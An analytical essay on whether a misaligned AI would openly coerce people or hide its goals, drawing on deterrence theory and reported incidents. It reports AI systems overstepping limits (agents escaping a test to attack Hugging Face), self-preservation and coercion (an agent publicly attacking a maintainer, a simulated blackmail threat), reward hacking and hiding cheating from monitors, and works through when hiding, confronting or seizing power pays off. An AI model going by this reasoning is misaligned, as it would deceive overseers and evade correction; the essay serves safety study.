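The models clearly thought about each other's likely behavior. Because GPT-5.2 had repeatedly backed down, Claude judged that it would not carry out its threats and wrote that it lacked "true resolve". GPT-5.2's threats failed partly because its actions were usually milder than its warnings. Its opponents backed down after two of the seven turns in which it used nuclear weapons, compared with two of 21 for Claude and Gemini together. The study suggests that these attacks may have worked better because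 they were unexpected. But if all three models' attacks were equally effective, GPT-5.2 would still get at least two of the four successes by chance about a quarter of the time.

The study found that nuclear escalation gained territory, even though it rarely made anyone back down, so the models were not necessarily reckless to keep using it. A player who wanted territory could reasonably have accepted making an opponent angry. To judge whether nuclear attacks made opponents less willing to back down, we would also need to compare the four retreats in 28 turns with how often opponents retreated after milder moves.

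The games are weak evidence of how an AI would act in a conflict with its developers. Threats are a normal part of a nuclear crisis, and a model playing a nuclear power can't pretend that it has no interest in the outcome. Any retaliation falls on an imaginary country, and the model doesn't risk being shut down. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), a test of how models handle escalation, proliferation and arms control, also concerns conflicts between states. Such studies can show that a model understands credibility and retaliation, which it would need for either threats or concealment, but not which of the two it would use to protect itself.

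### Coercion and concealment in ordinary use

At least one AI agent has openly tried to coerce someone outside a simulation. Lynch and colleagues describe an agent called MJ Rathbun, which submitted a change to matplotlib, a free software library for drawing charts. When a maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing the decision. An agent trying to avoid attention would be unlikely to do this. But the stakes were low, and the agent may never have considered how people would react.

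Shaffer Shane and colleagues looked for such cases more systematically, collecting more than 183,000 posts on X in which people had shared conversations with AI systems or records of what AI agents had done. They found 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026, none of them catastrophic, in which a system seemed to pursue a goal its users did not want, hide something from them, or both. The monthly number of incidents rose almost fivefold, while posts discussing such behavior rose by 70%, so growing public interest probably doesn't explain all the increase.

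We can't tell from these incidents whether AI systems prefer concealment to threats. The researchers were searching for hidden misbehavior, so they were likely to find more of it than of open coercion. On the other hand, users can only post about deception they notice, so the data would miss the most successful concealment, while a threat is obvious to the person who receives it. The research organization METR has separately documented 44 incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In some, agents faked results or broke out of test environments, and METR wants outside experts to investigate the worst cases.

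### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious known case happened in July 2026, when OpenAI models in a cybersecurity test escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No human told them to. OpenAI (2026) concluded that the models were looking for answers to the test, and it did not report that they demanded anything. In Schelling's terms, the models were taking something by force, so they did not need to make anyone hand it over.

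METR and Redwood Research, another organization that studies AI risks, found that the agents went to great lengths to pass the test by cheating but only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Some agents refused to take part in the attack. In the refusals quoted in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents call the attack unethical or outside their task, and none mentions a fear of being caught or shut down. The published excerpts are a small sample, but they are a reminder that an AI can hold back for reasons unrelated to a backlash.

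Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, before it knew who was responsible, and OpenAI disclosed its models' role five days later. OpenAI deactivated the main model involved, a research prototype, and restricted access to it. In late July, the company also paused training for two weeks. On August 26, it called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. It said its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, was still on hold.

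Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, members of the House of Representatives unveiled a bill on shutting down dangerous AI models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). The bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, had sponsors from both parties. It would require leading AI companies to build a way to shut their models down and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it (Stan, 2026, *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*).

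In September, senators from both parties demanded information from OpenAI (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). On September 29, an advocacy group sued OpenAI in California, seeking a court order to keep the company's agents out of other organizations' computers. OpenAI said the suit had no merit. On September 30, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue AI", where its chairman, Josh Hawley, argued that AI developers should pay for the damage their systems cause. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) covers both the lawsuit and the hearing.

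### What the attack caused

The attack clearly caused some of these reactions. OpenAI shut away the prototype because of what it had done, and the lawsuit is about the attack. OpenAI attributed its stronger safeguards to both the attack and the abilities of Astra, a model it was about to release. The attack's influence on the House bill is less clear. The bill came only two days after OpenAI's disclosure, so its sponsors may already have been working on the idea. If so, the attack explains the bill's timing and the attention it received better than its content. Hawley also spoke of a growing number of AI-related cyber incidents, of which Hugging Face was the most prominent.

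*OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training again in September after an agent that was not supposed to have internet access sent questions to a public chatbot on September 20. This was far less harmful than breaking into another company. OpenAI may have responded so strongly because the Hugging Face attack had made it more cautious, or because the escape showed that its new safeguards did not work. The escape does not show that deterrence failed, since the agent may have known nothing about the July attack or the pause that followed.

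A rough comparison supports the backlash claim. An OpenAI team had noticed some of the same misbehavior in late May, but the company did not pause training then. An OpenAI employee told TIME reporter Booth that related incidents had been "happening for a while" inside the company (*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, 2026). The company responded much more strongly once the models had harmed another company and the public knew about it.

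But the attack was more serious than the earlier misbehavior, and OpenAI says the leaders handling its first security response in July did not understand what the agents had been doing. If they had known, they might have paused training even without publicity. As with Colonial Pipeline, the effect of public attention is hard to separate from the effect of the harm.

Much of the public reaction also depended on OpenAI's decision to come forward. As Booth explains, laws in California and New York require companies to report an incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Hugging Face had already announced that an AI agent had attacked it, but without OpenAI's disclosure the public might not have learned whose agent it was.

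The episode shows that an AI system can provoke a shutdown, lawsuits and proposed laws without threatening anyone. Because the models made no demand, it isn't evidence of how governments would respond to an AI that openly threatened people.

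## Whether the lesson transfers to a misaligned AI

Several researchers think a misaligned AI would avoid openly threatening people while they could still shut it down, because a threat would reveal its misalignment. An AI that followed this reasoning would hide any goals its developers didn't share, which goes further than the lesson people draw from Colonial Pipeline. A gang that learned that lesson would still extort companies but leave pipelines alone.

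### The argument for hiding

The argument has five steps.

1. A misaligned AI wants something that its developers would not allow.
2. While it is weaker than they are, they can shut it down or retrain it.
3. An open threat or attack would show them what it wants and prompt them to do so.
4. If nobody finds out, it may later become too strong for them to stop.
5. It should therefore behave well until then.

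Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that an AI that wants to preserve itself has reason to hide its goals and pretend to share people's goals while people are more powerful. Once it can get its way, it drops the pretense, which researchers call a "treacherous turn". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares such an AI to King Lear's elder daughters, who professed love for their father only as long as it helped them. Hendrycks and colleagues, in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), compare it to Volkswagen, whose cars produced low emissions only during laboratory tests.

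*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by the research organization Forethought, gives a particularly clear version of step 3. Forethought imagines an AI that wants to make paperclips. If the AI started making them while people still controlled it, they would quickly modify it or shut it down. But Forethought uses this example to explain why the AI might rebel. An AI that can never get what it wants under human control loses little if its rebellion fails, so fear of a shutdown gives it a reason to hide only if it expects a better chance later.

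Researchers dispute step 3. *Takeover Not Required*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, casts doubt on whether governments could agree on a large shutdown in time. *Will there be warning shots?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, questions how people have responded to earlier signs of danger.

The argument also applies only to an AI that plans far ahead. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of an AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task. Extra computing power might help it, but it may not have time to hack into other machines to get any. An AI that cares only about the next ten minutes has no use for a plan that takes two years to work, though it might still make a quick threat.

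### How long to wait

Suppose an AI could either make an open threat today, with a 5% chance of getting what it wants, or hide, with a 30% chance of getting the same thing later. Failure means permanent shutdown in both cases. The AI does better by hiding, because hiding is six times as likely to work. But if hiding has only a 2% chance of working, the AI does better by making the threat now. All of these figures are invented.

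The AI's estimate has to cover everything that could go wrong while it waits. Suppose that each month there is a 10% chance that its developers will discover its aims or replace it, and that its plan has a 90% chance of working if it lasts long enough to try. If it needs to hide for a year, it has a 28% chance of lasting that long and about a 25% chance of success overall. Hiding beats the 5% threat if the wait is 27 months or less. If the monthly risk rises to 30%, the limit falls to eight months. Better monitoring would catch more hidden AIs, but it could also push the remaining ones to act sooner.

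The AI could also hide at first and threaten its developers only if it learned that they were about to replace it. For the AI with the 2% plan, this is better than threatening them immediately if it would get a warning in more than about 61% of the cases where the plan fails. Open threats may therefore be most likely just before a planned shutdown. Claude Opus 4 threatened an executive at that point in Anthropic's simulation, although the researchers had chosen the timing.

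An AI may also do best to neither hide a plan nor threaten anyone. Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) compares an AI's best plan for seizing power with the best thing it could do without seizing power. As a rough inequality, the AI should try to seize power when

s × (V − H) − (1 − s) × F > B

where s is its chance of success, V is how much it values the power, H is how much it dislikes what it must do to get there, F is how much it dislikes trying and failing, and B is how much it values its best harmless option.

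If V is 100 and both H and F are zero, a threat with a 5% chance of success is worth 5. An AI that gets more than 5 from its ordinary job should do that job instead. If H is 40, because the AI objects to threatening people, the threat is worth only 3.

Carlsmith illustrates the same factors with an employee who has an even chance of getting away with stealing $10 million from the company. The employee might stay honest out of fear of prison, but also because the job is pleasant or because stealing is wrong. The simple rule for when a gang should attack leaves out the last two reasons. They could matter a lot for AI systems, since some of OpenAI's agents refused on ethical grounds to join the attack on Hugging Face.

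### How an AI's position differs from a gang's

An AI and a ransomware gang face different consequences for provoking people. In the table, restraint means holding off on open threats and attacks, whether or not the AI has a hidden plan.

| Condition | Ransomware gang | Misaligned AI | Is the AI more likely than a gang to show restraint? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of a crackdown | Often some weeks of lost income; sometimes prison | Permanent shutdown, or retraining that changes its goals | More likely, unless it expects to be replaced soon anyway |
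| A new start | A new name with the same people and code | None until a copy escapes | More likely before an escape, less likely after one |
| Safe haven | Russia, for many operators | None on its developer's computers | More likely, unless someone powerful protects it |
| Repeated game | Attacks many victims and can learn from the response | May get only one serious attempt | More likely if people won't trust its promises; less likely if it has no future to protect |
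| Shared blame | Operators, affiliates and other gangs share the consequences | Developers can retrain every copy, and people may restrict other AIs too | More likely if it cares about its copies; less likely if only unrelated AIs suffer |
| Fear of loss | Most members presumably fear prison | Depends on its goals and its attitude to risk | Could go either way |

A developer can try to change what a misaligned AI wants by retraining it. Punishing gangs has no real equivalent, since police can take a criminal's money but can't make the criminal stop wanting it. For the AI, retraining could be as bad as a shutdown, because the retrained AI would no longer pursue the original goal.

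How much a shutdown matters to an AI also depends on what it cares about. A company can run many copies of the same model at once, and Forethought distinguishes copies that care about what the others receive from copies that care only about themselves. A copy that cares only about itself has very little to lose if it will stop running anyway when its task ends this afternoon. But one threat could lead the developer to retrain the whole model, so a copy that cares about all the others has much more to lose.

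An AI that escaped would be in a position more like DarkSide's. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* suggests that it could copy itself to poorly monitored data centers and hire people as armed guards. It could also offer a country advanced weapons in return for protection. Such an AI could survive the loss of some of its copies, much as DarkSide's operators survived the loss of their name. But it would have to escape first, and if it made an open threat before then, its developers would know to stop it.

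Competition between companies could give a misaligned AI a weaker kind of haven. In the AI Futures Project's scenario AI 2027, a company called OpenBrain discovers that its most capable model is misaligned and shuts it down. The project's later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), gives OpenBrain two rivals only a month behind. A company in that position might lose its lead by shutting down its best model, so it would have a reason to play down warning signs. Governments could make this haven less reliable by requiring every company to respond to a misaligned model in the same way.

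Extortion is harder for an AI making its first serious threat than for an established gang. The AI has no record of keeping its promises, so people have little reason to believe that it will leave them alone if they give in. If it expects them to refuse, it should hold back. But an AI that plans to make only one demand has no reputation to protect, so it can break its promise as soon as it gets what it wants.

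A gang can also see how governments respond to one attack and adjust the next. An AI that its developers shut down learns nothing from the experience, but its successors might. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) warn in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that developers train AI systems on public discussions of how to detect and counter malicious behavior, and compare this to giving an adversary our war plans. A later model could read how people caught an earlier one. It might conclude that it should behave well, or just that it should avoid the mistake that exposed the earlier model.

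Shared blame could weaken restraint among AIs, as it does among gangs. One AI's attack could lead governments to restrict every advanced model. If the other models have different goals from the attacker's, the restrictions on them give it no reason to hold back.

An AI might do visible harm and escape blame altogether by hiding its role. Generous and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory point out that a threat of punishment deters only attackers who think they might be caught. AI could make it very difficult to trace a sophisticated cyberattack or a slow-acting biological weapon. Extortion makes hiding harder because the AI has to send a demand and receive something in return, but ransomware gangs have done that for years under invented names.

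Generous and colleagues also argue that deterrence might not make sense against a powerful AI outside human control, because a self-preserving AI is unlikely to share the incentives that deterrence relies on. This seems too sweeping, since an AI that wants to preserve itself has something to lose. Their argument is more convincing for an AI that can copy itself and secure its own computers and electricity. Sanctions and even military force might do such an AI little harm, so it could understand a threat of retaliation and still ignore it.

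Attitudes to risk can matter as much as the size of the loss. In one of Forethought's examples, an AI has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. If it values each additional dollar as much as the last, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to prevent a rebellion. Now suppose instead that additional money quickly matters less to it, with its satisfaction from *w* dollars given by

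u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

This AI would accept $394, even if it thought people were only 51% likely to pay. The two AIs have the same chance of winning and face the same people, but only the second is easy to deter. Forethought proposes training AIs to be this cautious and has sketched some ways to do it.

### When an AI might threaten people openly

A misaligned AI might resort to open coercion if it had little time left to act. Bengio and colleagues note that an AI might feel pressed to act against people if it knew a new version would replace it, even if it was unsure its plan would work. AI companies replace their models often, so many misaligned AIs could be in this position. Bengio and colleagues suggest that developers could fake an upcoming replacement to see whether an AI reveals hostile goals, but only with extreme care and in an isolated environment. If developers did this often,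 AIs might treat every announced replacement as a possible test and hide any hostile goals.

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* examines misaligned AIs with at most a 1% chance of gaining significant control over the future. At those odds, the AI in the waiting example should choose the 5% threat. But Redwood's fictional example, CoCo-Q, never makes a threat. It mostly does what people ask and quietly sabotages safety research where its work is hard to check. It finds security holes in its data center but no opportunity that seems worth the risk of getting caught.

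CoCo-Q's behavior makes sense if an open threat is even less likely to work than hiding. An AI that can't overpower a company probably can't extort much from it either, so 5% may be far too high.

A weak AI might also stay quiet to help its successors. If the next model shares its goals, the old one doesn't need to survive to achieve them, and an open threat would put the new model at risk too. The old AI could also hope that a successor would repay it, or secretly try to give the successor its own goals. Redwood Research doubts these options are very promising. Different training may give the successor different goals, and the two AIs can't negotiate before the successor exists. To pass on its own goals, the old AI would have to succeed where the company failed in training it, while hiding its work.

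A stronger AI might try to deter people from shutting it down. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* describes an AI that designs a highly lethal, contagious biological weapon, proves that the weapon works, and threatens mutually assured destruction if people move against the AI. People who believed the threat might leave the AI running even though they knew it was hostile.

Such a threat is hard to set up. The AI has to convince people that the weapon would still be released after they shut it down, perhaps by an escaped copy. It also has to convince them that they will be safe if they leave it alone, because otherwise they might as well attack immediately. An AI can easily make threats that do not meet these conditions. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a philosophy professor that it could blackmail, hack and ruin him, but nothing suggests that it was able to.

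The AI would also have to build the weapon in secret, because people would have good reason to stop it before it could carry out its threat. Hiding and threatening would then be two stages of the same plan. A long period of good behavior is therefore weak evidence that an AI will never make threats, since an AI that isn't ready could behave the same way as a harmless one.

Even a successful threat might bring only a temporary peace. Bengio and colleagues explain that two countries with nuclear weapons can avoid war because each knows that attacking the other could mean its own destruction. If one finds a reliable way to destroy the other, it loses that reason to hold back. The researchers think a bargain between people and an AI that wants to preserve itself would likewise probably last only until the AI could take over.

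People's dependence on an AI could protect it from being shut down, even if it had no weapons. MIRI describes a hospital that saves 200 patients a week with AI and would save only 100 without it, so 100 more patients would die each week if the AI were switched off. An AI that ran enough hospitals and power grids might not have to threaten anybody, because everyone would already know how much harm a shutdown would cause. People come to depend on an AI more the longer it behaves well, which gives a misaligned AI another reason to wait.

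Finally, an AI may be strong enough not to care how people respond. Carlsmith argues that the classic case for expecting AIs to seize power assumes an AI that can take over very easily and in many different ways. It then has little reason to fear failure, and it can probably find a method that it doesn't object to. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an AI like this. It receives a reward *r* in each period, and people shut it down with probability *p* per period unless it takes control. Cooperating is worth

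r / (1 − γ(1 − p))

and confronting people is worth

γr / (1 − γ) − C

where γ is the weight it gives to the next period's reward compared with this one's, and C is the cost of the confrontation. If γ is 0.99 and *p* is 1%, cooperating is worth about 50*r* and confrontation is worth 99*r* − C. The AI should confront people unless that costs it more than about 49 periods of reward.

The model assumes that confrontation always succeeds, and its result depends heavily on that assumption. If failure meant a shutdown, and confrontation had no other downside, this AI would need about a 51% chance of success for confrontation to be worthwhile. If people shut it down with a 10% probability per period, it would need only a 9% chance, because it would have less to lose by fighting.

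Saklakov also keeps *p*, the chance of shutdown, the same however the AI behaves, much as some ransomware models keep the risk of arrest the same whichever victim a gang attacks. If people shut down only AIs that misbehaved, *p* would be zero for an AI that cooperated. Cooperating would then be worth 100*r*, and confrontation would never be worth more. This depends on the AI getting as much reward under human control as outside it, and Forethought's paperclip maker would get less under human control.

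Saklakov's AI also has no reason to wait, because its chance of winning is already 100%. The model therefore can't be used to test the argument for hiding, which depends on the AI becoming stronger. Saklakov then assumes that people and the AI know each other's incentives, and finds that they can't live together peacefully if the AI would lose nothing by fighting, because people would see the danger and shut it down first. This gives such an AI a good reason to hide its incentives until it is strong enough to win.

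An AI that could win any fight might still prefer to make threats. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to rule a flourishing kingdom but could conquer it only by destroying it with nuclear weapons. If the current ruler surrendered to a threat, the kingdom would be handed over intact. An AI that wanted working factories and power stations could have the same reason to threaten people first.

### Whether punishment teaches AIs to hide

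If people respond forcefully only to the misbehavior they see, they may teach AIs to hide it. Christiano (2023), in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, gives the example of an AI that disables a server during training and gets a low score for it. The AI might learn not to disable servers, or it might learn to make sure nobody marks it down for doing so. Either behavior would have avoided the low score, and Christiano is unsure which one training would produce.

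Some evidence points to the worse outcome. When OpenAI penalized a model for writing in its reasoning that it intended to cheat, the model kept cheating but stopped admitting it, according to Transformer's *Misaligned AI is no longer just theory*. But OpenAI was penalizing the admissions, so it isn't surprising that they stopped. The result is weaker evidence about what happens when developers punish the cheating itself, and it provides very little evidence about threats.

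Even if punishment works well, it can make the remaining problem harder to see. Suppose that out of 100 models, 50 misbehave openly and 10 misbehave in secret. The developers retrain the 50 they caught, and half of those learn to behave while the other half learn to hide their misbehavior. The number of models that misbehave falls from 60 to 35, but the number of visible cases falls from 50 to zero, so a developer who counts only visible cases will think the problem is gone. If 90% of the retrained models learned to behave, 15 models would still misbehave in secret, and the visible count would still be zero.

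The crime forums' bans on ransomware advertising after Colonial may have hidden the business. Attacks can still be counted because the victims know they were attacked, but the developers of a hidden misaligned AI might have no victims to count.

The main reply is that early failures also teach defenders. *Preparing for a warning shot* defines a warning shot as a public display of misalignment that falls short of an existential catastrophe. Early arguments about AI risk often assumed there would be no meaningful warning shots, but the post argues that this now looks less likely. Christiano similarly expects clear experimental evidence in advance if these problems are real. An AI that disables one server and gets caught has made a mistake by its own standards, and AIs may make several such mistakes before they learn to avoid detection.

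The first AIs to attack openly will tend to be the ones that most overestimate their chances. Many of them will probably fail, and people can then fix the weaknesses those AIs used and watch more carefully for similar behavior. But defenders will mostly learn from rash AIs. A monitor that would have caught all of them might still miss a patient one, and there would be no failed attempt to reveal the gap.

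Developers could limit this problem by not training against everything they detect. If they use one monitor to punish misbehavior and a second only to measure it, training is less likely to teach the model to evade the second. However, a model that learns to fool the first monitor may fool the second too. Developers would also have to leave some bad behavior unpunished for a while, which would be hard to justify if the model were already running a hospital.

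AI companies could also reward AIs that come forward. Redwood Research proposes offering a misaligned AI a donation to a foundation that represents its interests if it reveals its goals and stops its sabotage. Like conditional repression of drug cartels, this is meant to make peaceful behavior more rewarding than attacking. But the AI would have to trust people with information that they could use against it, and they might promise the donation and then retrain the AI instead. Redwood therefore wants companies to build a record of keeping such promises.

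Persuading an AI to confess could still require a very large offer. Suppose the AI values each additional unit of resources as much as the last, gets nothing from its ordinary work and thinks there is a 50% chance that people will keep their word. If its hidden plan has a 30% chance of success, people would have to offer it more than 60% of everything it hoped to win. If its best alternative is an open threat with a 5% chance of success, an offer of more than 10% would be enough.
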